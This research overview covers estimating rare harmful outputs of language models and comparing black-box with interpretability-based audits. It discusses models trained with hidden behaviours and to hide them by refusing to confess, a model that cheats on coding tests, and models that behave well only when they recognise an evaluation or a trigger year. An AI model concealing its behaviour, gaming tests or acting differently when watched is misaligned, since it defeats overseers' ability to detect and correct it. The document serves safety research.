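Sampling works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above 0.03%. A model that answers a million messages could still fail on 300 of them. Ruling out rates above one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

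### When an independence claim is wrong

Knowing a model's structure can get around this limit. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a harmful output needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes at least three million runs in total, instead of 10¹⁸ for the output itself. With only a million runs per condition, there is a 37% chance of seeing no case of a given condition. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million runs per condition, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

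The saving in runs depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Recording all three conditions on the same runs would reveal this as soon as one of them occurred, but a weaker link is harder to detect. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the other two both hold one time in a thousand. The true probability is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Noticing the link would take about a thousand cases of the first condition, or a billion runs, which is about as many as it takes to see the harmful output itself. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from analysing the model rather than from sampling.

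The independence assumption can fail even in tiny systems. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit that outputs 1 if bits 1 and 2 are both on and bits 2 and 3 are both on. With random bits, each pair is on a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives a probability of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both pairs include bit 2.

### Rare tokens in small language models

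Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods of estimating how likely a transformer is to output a particular rare token when its input tokens are drawn at random. The transformers had one, two or four layers. One kind of input, for example, was "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The models always output the token with the highest probability, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

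The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds. The targets were up to 256 tokens per kind, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs. If the target never appeared in that many runs, plain sampling could show only that its probability was below about 1 in 22,000, which is true of every target.

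Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is an input's original probability and *q*(*x*) its new one, each hit counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1:

probability of the output = average over inputs from *q* of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *x* is a hit, otherwise 0]

In the switch network with dials, the output falls below −5 only when the dials add up to more than 7, which happens about four times in ten million. Drawing each dial from a normal distribution centred on 3.5 instead of 0 makes it happen half the time. To correct for this, a hit where the dials add up to 8 counts as only 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of a hit. A thousand runs then give the probability to within about 8%, whereas plain sampling would need over 400 million runs for the same accuracy.

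Choosing 3.5 requires knowing what lowers the output. For language models, Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate how much the target token's score would change if a given input token changed. One version of their method considers each position separately and makes tokens that help the target more likely there. Another takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that matter only together, such as a repeated token.

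Activation extrapolation estimates the probability without looking for inputs that produce the target. In the main version, Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's final step on 65,536 random inputs. They split each set of activations into the part along one chosen direction and the rest, then combined every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. If the target requires an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs, the sample would contain six or seven cases of each but probably none of both. Recombining the parts would give an estimate of 10⁻⁸. As with the three conditions, this is right only if the parts are independent. Wu and Hilton made sure that the parts were uncorrelated, which is a weaker property than independence.

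A simpler version fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

### Why importance sampling won

If *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's main error measure is

error = *r* − ln *r* − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives averages over the eight kinds of input. The last column shows the factor by which estimates were typically off, calculated from their squared error on a logarithmic scale.

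| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical miss, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| Curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 times |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

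The best single guess is used as a baseline in place of plain sampling, which would return zero for most targets. Both kinds of importance sampling beat the other methods on average at every model size. The random-walk version did best on the larger models, probably because the effects of separate tokens add up less simply in them.

Importance sampling has the advantage that every hit is a real input on which the model produced the target output. A poorly chosen sampling distribution wastes runs, but the weighting keeps the estimate right on average. Recombining activations adds an error that more runs can't remove. When Wu and Hilton gave this method a much larger sample, its estimates improved and then levelled off, still less accurate than those from importance sampling.

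The winning method needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, but it doesn't need an account of how the model chooses a token. The result is therefore evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, and much weaker evidence that explaining them is useful.

The results also depend on how one scores the estimates. The methods often returned zero, which would make the error infinite under Wu and Hilton's measure, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a measure that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while recombining activations overestimated the probabilities, especially for those targets.

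Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that searches the space of activations in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that bring the target's score closest to the top, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process until the target has the highest score. If eight stages each keep a tenth of the activations, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination did better on a measure that penalizes underestimates more heavily, because its errors are mostly overestimates. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias. The new method's weaknesses are that it relies on a fitted distribution of activations and that some activations it reaches may not correspond to any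 text.

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that methods which examine internals are more promising here than black-box ones. But recombining activations would reveal the danger only if the components of the bad behaviour already appeared separately in ordinary runs.

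### Extrapolating from the most extreme queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its forecasts on the queries most likely to produce a bad behaviour, whereas ordinary forecasts from behaviour use a model's typical results. For each query it measures the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows that behaviour. Two queries that have so far produced only safe answers may have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

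They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest-scoring queries. The worst of *n* queries corresponds to a share of 1/*n*, so the forecast is

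ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

The slope *a* is negative, so the forecast rises with *n*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log *p* by the same factor. If −log *p* is 8 for the worst of 100 queries and 4 for the worst of 1,000, the formula gives 2 for the worst of 10,000 and 1 for the worst of 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

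To test this, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and ran them on Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst. In most experiments the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

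| Forecast | Average miss, top ten queries | Average miss, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 times | 330 times |

These factors come from average errors on a logarithmic scale, and a few very bad forecasts can dominate those averages. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to about 20. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

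A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues' approach is easier to apply to a large model than Wu and Hilton's, because it needs only queries and the probabilities of answers. Importance sampling over inputs also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, to calculate *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Wu and Hilton had one because they drew each token independently, but the tokens in real messages depend on one another. Jones and colleagues instead assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if users adapt or find new uses for the model.

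Both kinds of extrapolation also assume that the unseen extremes continue a pattern visible in the data. Jones and colleagues extend a fitted line across up to 900 times as many queries. Recombining activations from 65,536 runs goes further, to events about 15,000 times rarer than one in 65,536, but relies on independence. A fitted line would give no warning about the model that waits for 2032 if none of the test queries raised the probability of the bad behaviour even slightly. Neither paper tests both approaches on the same task, so comparing their errors can't show which is better.

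### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to larger language models. Unlike earlier work, it keeps the query fixed and estimates how often the model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. Such estimates matter even for models that seem safe. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

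To find such answers faster, they make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference to the model's activations while it writes. The copy produces harmful answers more often, and each one counts according to how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy

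Pushing the activations too hard produces answers that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore use a tenth of the requests to choose how hard to push and how much to blend the copy with the original.

Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 harmless answers from the original model would show only that the probability was below 0.6%. Here, knowing one thing about the internals, a direction in the activations that affects harmfulness, does improve on a behavioural baseline. Using this direction is also less risky than relying on an independence claim, because the weights correct for an imperfect direction. However, the estimate will usually be too low if the copy never produces the kind of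 harmful answer that the original would.

An accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to similar ones. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 1 in 700. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a much easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the 70% group was little more than twice the size of the 30% group, and the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both.

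The smallest estimates remain unchecked. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. Some of their estimates are below 10⁻¹¹, which would take hundreds of billions of answers to confirm by plain sampling.

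## What internal tools add to a behavioural audit

An audit of an AI model is a structured search for problems, often by people outside the company that built it. Auditors can't run billions of queries, so how much they learn depends partly on what else the developer lets them examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compared black-box access, which allows only queries, with white-box access, which also lets auditors inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. They also recommended "outside-the-box" access to materials such as the training data and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had until then relied mainly on queries.

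Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a failure, but that no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets auditors use two further techniques, neither of which requires an account of how the model works. They can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to construct inputs that cause failures. They can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

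Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of interpretability with a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which this doesn't seem to happen. If no probe could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers, because a model can't react to information it doesn't hold. However, a model that can repeat what users said about their politics must hold that information. A probe would then succeed, but this would not show whether the answers depend on the user's politics, just as a probe on the idle unit h3 in the switch network shows nothing about the output.

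The blogger mathbabe, in *black box auditing is fine* (2024), accepts another of their points, that queries give little help with fixing a problem, but argues that this doesn't matter because fixing problems is an engineer's job. On this view, an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only those that are easy to fix. This argument doesn't address whether queries are enough to find the problems.

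Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much each one improves an audit. In 2026 several groups measured this by giving the same automated auditor different tools.

### Models with known rules

The *Pando* benchmark, by Zhong and colleagues, consists of 720 copies of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. Each copy has learned to give a yes-or-no answer about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. An input has ten labelled fields, five with numbers and five with two possible values. A decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines the answer. For example, a rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

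A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to give a misleading explanation, based on a different rule that shares no fields with the real one. The rest were not trained to explain their answers. The auditor gets an explanation by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

The auditor uses ten of the model's answers, chosen at random, to predict 90 others. In some conditions, the auditor also uses one interpretability tool's output on the same ten inputs.

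### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues' limit on what a tool can add, √(½ · *I*), follows from a short argument. Let *p* be the probability that the model's next answer is yes, given the ten answers, any explanation and the new input. The best possible predictor chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. Seeing the tool's output changes the probability from *p* to *q*. The predictor's chance of being right can't rise by more than the size of this change, so

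gain in accuracy ≤ average of |*q* − *p*| ≤ √(½ · *I*)

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that a large change in a probability requires a large amount of information. *I* is the average information the tool's output provides about the next answer, beyond what the predictor already had.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely before the auditor uses the tool, and that the tool moves the probability of yes to either 60% or 40%, equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The information is

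*I* = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201 nats

and the limit is √0.01007, or 10.03 percentage points, almost exactly the real gain.

But a tool can also supply information that doesn't help the predictor choose an answer. If the tool moves the probability of yes from 75% to either 85% or 65%, the predictor should say yes either way and gains nothing. The tool has still supplied about 0.027 nats, for which the limit is 11.7 points. A tool is therefore useless if *I* is zero, but it may also be useless if *I* is positive.

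### Which tools helped

The tools in *Pando* provide different kinds of information about the model. Gradient attribution estimates how much each word in the input affects the gap between the model's scores for yes and no. Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant that changes some of the rules for tracing influence backwards through the network. The logit lens shows which words activations from the middle of the network would produce if they were the final ones. The sparse autoencoder tool lists active features with their labels, and circuit tracing graphs how such features affect one another and the answer.

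The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The 90% intervals are mostly about two points either way.

| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
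| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking models to explain themselves gave the best predictions when their explanations were truthful. When they weren't, RelP improved predictions by about four to five points over using the models' answers alone, while sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Predictions were slightly worse with misleading explanations than with none.

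Only the auditor that asked for an explanation received one, so the middle column compares a truthful explanation with each tool. It doesn't show what a tool would add for an auditor that already had the explanation.

RelP helped more with identifying the fields in a rule than with working out the rule itself. Zhong and colleagues scored each auditor on whether it named the right fields, using F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly included ones. Without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, the score rose by 22.7 points, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree that uses four fields has 15 decision points, and ten answers are too few to locate all the numerical thresholds.

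RelP also helped more when there were fewer answers. With three answers instead of ten, its lead over the answers alone was about ten points in both groups of models without truthful explanations.

### Prior knowledge as a substitute for access

The program in the last row of the table takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten answers, without examining the model's internals. For models with misleading explanations, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for RelP.

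Knowing the form of the rule eliminates most of the possible rules before the first query. If all ten fields had two values, there would be 1,024 possible inputs, and someone who knew nothing about the rule would learn nothing about the other 1,014 from ten answers. Someone who knew that the rule used a single field would have only 20 candidates, two for each field. A wrong candidate that used another field would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the answers to ten random inputs, so ten answers would nearly always be enough to identify the rule.

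The results fit this reasoning. Among models with no training in explanation, the tree program was right slightly more often than RelP for one-field rules (97.3% against 96.6%), but RelP was right more often for two-field rules (90.4% against 86.6%) and three-field rules (70.9% against 66.2%). When rules are more complex, more candidate rules fit the ten answers, and knowing which fields matter helps to choose among them.

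The tree program also shows that the language model auditor missed some of the information in the ten answers. Some of RelP's gain may therefore come from pointing the auditor to a pattern already visible in those answers. In a real audit nobody knows the form of the rule, so internal access may help more than the tree program's results suggest.

Real auditors can choose their queries, but Zhong and colleagues gave every method the same random inputs so that the results wouldn't also depend on how well each auditor chose. This prevents auditors from changing one field at a time, the obvious way to find out which fields matter. With ten two-valued fields and a rule that uses only one, ten chosen queries always find the field. The auditor tries one input and then changes nine of the fields in turn, and if the answer never changes, the rule must use the tenth. Gradients provide similar information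 without the extra queries, so their advantage could shrink against an auditor who can run this test.

### Reading the input instead of the decision

In one *Pando* model, the rule was to buy any used car. For a used white BMW from 2016, RelP gave its highest score, 7.85, to the car's condition, but the price scored nearly as high, at 6.82. The logit lens showed mostly that the model was about to say yes, which the auditor already knew. One version of the sparse autoencoder tool listed features for condition, but also for the BMW brand, particular car models and safety equipment. All these features were active because the text described a car, and the list did not show which of them affected the answer.

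Zhong and colleagues analysed what explained the variation in each tool's scores for the two-valued fields. Whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for plain gradients, but only 2% for the logit lens. Which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens. The sparse autoencoder tools' scores separated fields in the rule from the others no better than chance.

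In the switch network, a tool that reads activations would report the idle unit h3, even though the output's gradient with respect to h3 is zero. Gradients measure a unit's effect on the output, but only for small changes around the current input.

Better use of the same tools made little difference. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the auditor. The best version beat RelP by only one to two points. The agent also tried sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and other signals, but found nothing better than gradients.

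### Searching for hidden behaviours

In *Pando*, the auditor knows which decision to predict, but a real auditor may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors on this harder task, using 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions flatter every user, others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

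Half the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had appeared. Further training then taught all of them not to confess. One method had the model imitate transcripts from which a language model had removed the confessions. A stricter method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced confessions from about 51% to 2% of test prompts for models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for those trained on transcripts.

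The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It talked to the target model, used any extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess correctly described that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, one with conversation only and 12 with an added tool, and ran each 16 times per target model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

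Three of the query-based techniques make a model produce unusual text. Text completion has it continue a document outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. Each technique also had a version in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
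|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools were steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering towards honesty adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The five tools' average effect depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to conceal it.

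| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best internal tools. But even on the models where internal tools helped most, text completion with a helper did much better, at 86.6%. None of the 12 tools helped much on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, where the largest improvement over ordinary conversation was 2.1 points.

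In this comparison, the helper model could run 100 prompts in a single call, while sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens read activations from a fixed set of 50. Tool output did not count towards the limit on the agent's own writing. Some of the helper model's lead therefore comes from running more varied queries. The comparison is good evidence about which of these tools an auditor should choose, but weaker evidence about how much information the activations contain.

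Text completion also had an advantage specific to this benchmark, because models trained on documents about their own behaviour may reproduce similar text when asked to continue a document. An auditor with outside-the-box access could read the training documents directly.

*AuditBench* also measures only whether auditors can name the behaviour. An auditor who correctly reports a hidden loyalty has a coarse account of the model's internals, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test how well such descriptions predict the model's answers to new questions.

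### Why accurate evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model judge whether the results pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agent used some tools too little or used them badly. In two thirds of the audits where it had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. With prefilling, it often forced the model to start with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

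A tool can also distract an agent from a method that already works. With Petri's reports, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without the reports. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 without them. The total for the two behaviours rose only from 77 to 78. Agents with the reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. When models were steered towards honesty, they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those.

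The agent also had trouble turning a clue into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a real clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The agent had to think of the hidden behaviour itself, while the judge in the separate test already knew it and only had to recognise that a clue fitted it.

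Sometimes a clue did help the agent succeed. For one model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 audits without extra tools and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features concerned regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the query-based tools that had a helper.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that internal tools can complement conversation on some models, and that researchers should judge a tool by whether it improves whole audits. They also argue that the way a tool is packaged for the agent matters as much as the underlying technique, though this may become less important as agents grow more capable. Critics on a discussion forum were more pessimistic. They argued that the benchmark should have favoured internal tools, because the models had been trained to resist questioning but not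 to resist internal tools, yet the tools still did worse than questioning. Another commenter agreed that this counts against the current tools, but thought that some of the many untried ones might be much better.

The critics are right that training against confession should have made questioning less useful, but the best query-based tools got around this training by having the model write something other than an assistant's reply. The training also seems to have affected the internal tools, since their average effect on models trained on documents went from positive to negative when KTO replaced imitation.

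### How far planted behaviours represent natural ones

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they can check an audit's findings against a known answer. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find, and the way researchers plant a behaviour can change the results.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the behaviours with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement of it. In most cases, how easily a tool detected a behaviour differed substantially between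 training methods, but no method consistently made detection easiest or hardest across behaviours, tools and base models.

Behaviours were often harder to detect when Szablewski and colleagues used the most realistic method of training them into a model, which was to alter part of the data in one of its original training stages rather than add a short round of training at the end. Behaviours were also much harder to detect when a new model learned them by imitating the answers of a model that already had them. Tests on models given a short round of specialised training may therefore make internal tools look better than they are.

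Specialised training can also damage a model in ways that distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 *Pando* models from the group with no training in explanation. The models achieved 86% of the original model's score on an ordinary chat test. They scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked, where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's. Both scores recovered significantly when Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers.

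In one example, the released model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, and the audit went worse than it did with the retrained version. Some of the models' failure to give reasons in *Pando* may therefore be a side effect of training them to answer in one word, which makes asking a model look less useful than it might otherwise be. That training may also make some internal tools less effective. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat ability recovered most. This is a correlation, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the recovery caused the improvement.

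Researchers also planted biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. Internal tools helped find the racial bias, but one of them, steering the model towards honesty, made an age bias harder to find. Audits by conversation alone succeeded more often when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

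*Would this change your answer?* uses an automated investigator to look for odd behaviour that nobody planted. The investigator searches ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause of what it finds. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the two parameters to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

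The researchers gave a predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, did not improve predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for both studied models and for predictors from three companies, so a weak auditing agent is a less likely explanation here than in *AuditBench*.

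A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as submarines, so an auditor can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of the `randomNum` error, by contrast, was already in the prompt, but the predictor lacked the link between the parameter names and the mistake. The tools' output nearly always included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But the output of one tool, which describes activations in plain English, explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

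Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in most of *Pando*'s tools. Gradient attribution, which did track the decision in *Pando*, was not among the three tools tested here, so we can't tell from this test whether it would help with natural behaviours. The researchers also excluded interventions, because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to forecast. Some of the results may have been impossible to predict without running the experiment.

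Defenders of internal tools often say their real use is to suggest hypotheses, which auditors can then check in other ways. *Would this change your answer?* looks at four published cases in which a tool had supplied the explanation for an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

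The test covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and anyone who can query the model could make that edit and observe the result. Internal tools would be most valuable where no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model gave a particular answer because of an unstated suspicion that it was being tested.

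## Predicting behaviour when a model recognises that it is being tested

Editing a prompt can't show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, since the edited prompt is also a test. Such a model could pass any number of tests and still behave badly in later use. Forecasts from its past behaviour would then be wrong, because they assume that tests resemble later use.

### Why more tests do not correct the error

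Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *a* when it thinks someone is testing it and with probability *b* when it doesn't. Let *t* be the share of test runs in which it thinks so, and *d* the share of runs in ordinary use. Then

rate in tests = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*

rate in use = *d*·*a* + (1 − *d*)·*b*

rate in use − rate in tests = (*t* − *d*)·(*b* − *a*)

If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 5%, the rates might look like this.

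| Setting | Runs in which the model thinks it is in a test | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 96% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary use | 1% | 5.0% |

The typical sampling error is about 0.17 percentage points with 1,000 test runs and about 0.017 with 100,000. More runs bring the estimate closer to 0.3%, but the gap of 4.7 points stays the same because its formula doesn't include the number of runs. If the model recognised every test, the results would contain no information about *b*.

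Someone who could tell in which runs the model recognised the test could make a better prediction by excluding them. In the remaining 40 of the 1,000 runs, the model doesn't think it is in a test, and it misbehaves in about two of them, which gives the correct rate of 5%. An account of the model's internals could in principle identify the runs to exclude, but it would have to be accurate. If it missed half of them, 480 would be mixed in with the other 40, and the estimate would drop to about 0.5%.

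The formula also separates how often a model recognises tests from how accurate the tests are, which people often confuse. If *a* equals *b*, the tests are accurate even if the model recognises nearly all of them.

### How often models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, since a cautious model might raise the question and then dismiss it.

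Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' output connects the model's recognition of the test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

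None of these figures shows how often the same thing happens in ordinary use, which the formula also requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, does compare tests with ordinary use. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs of recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Anthropic found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of coding work inside the company, or roughly 0.3%.

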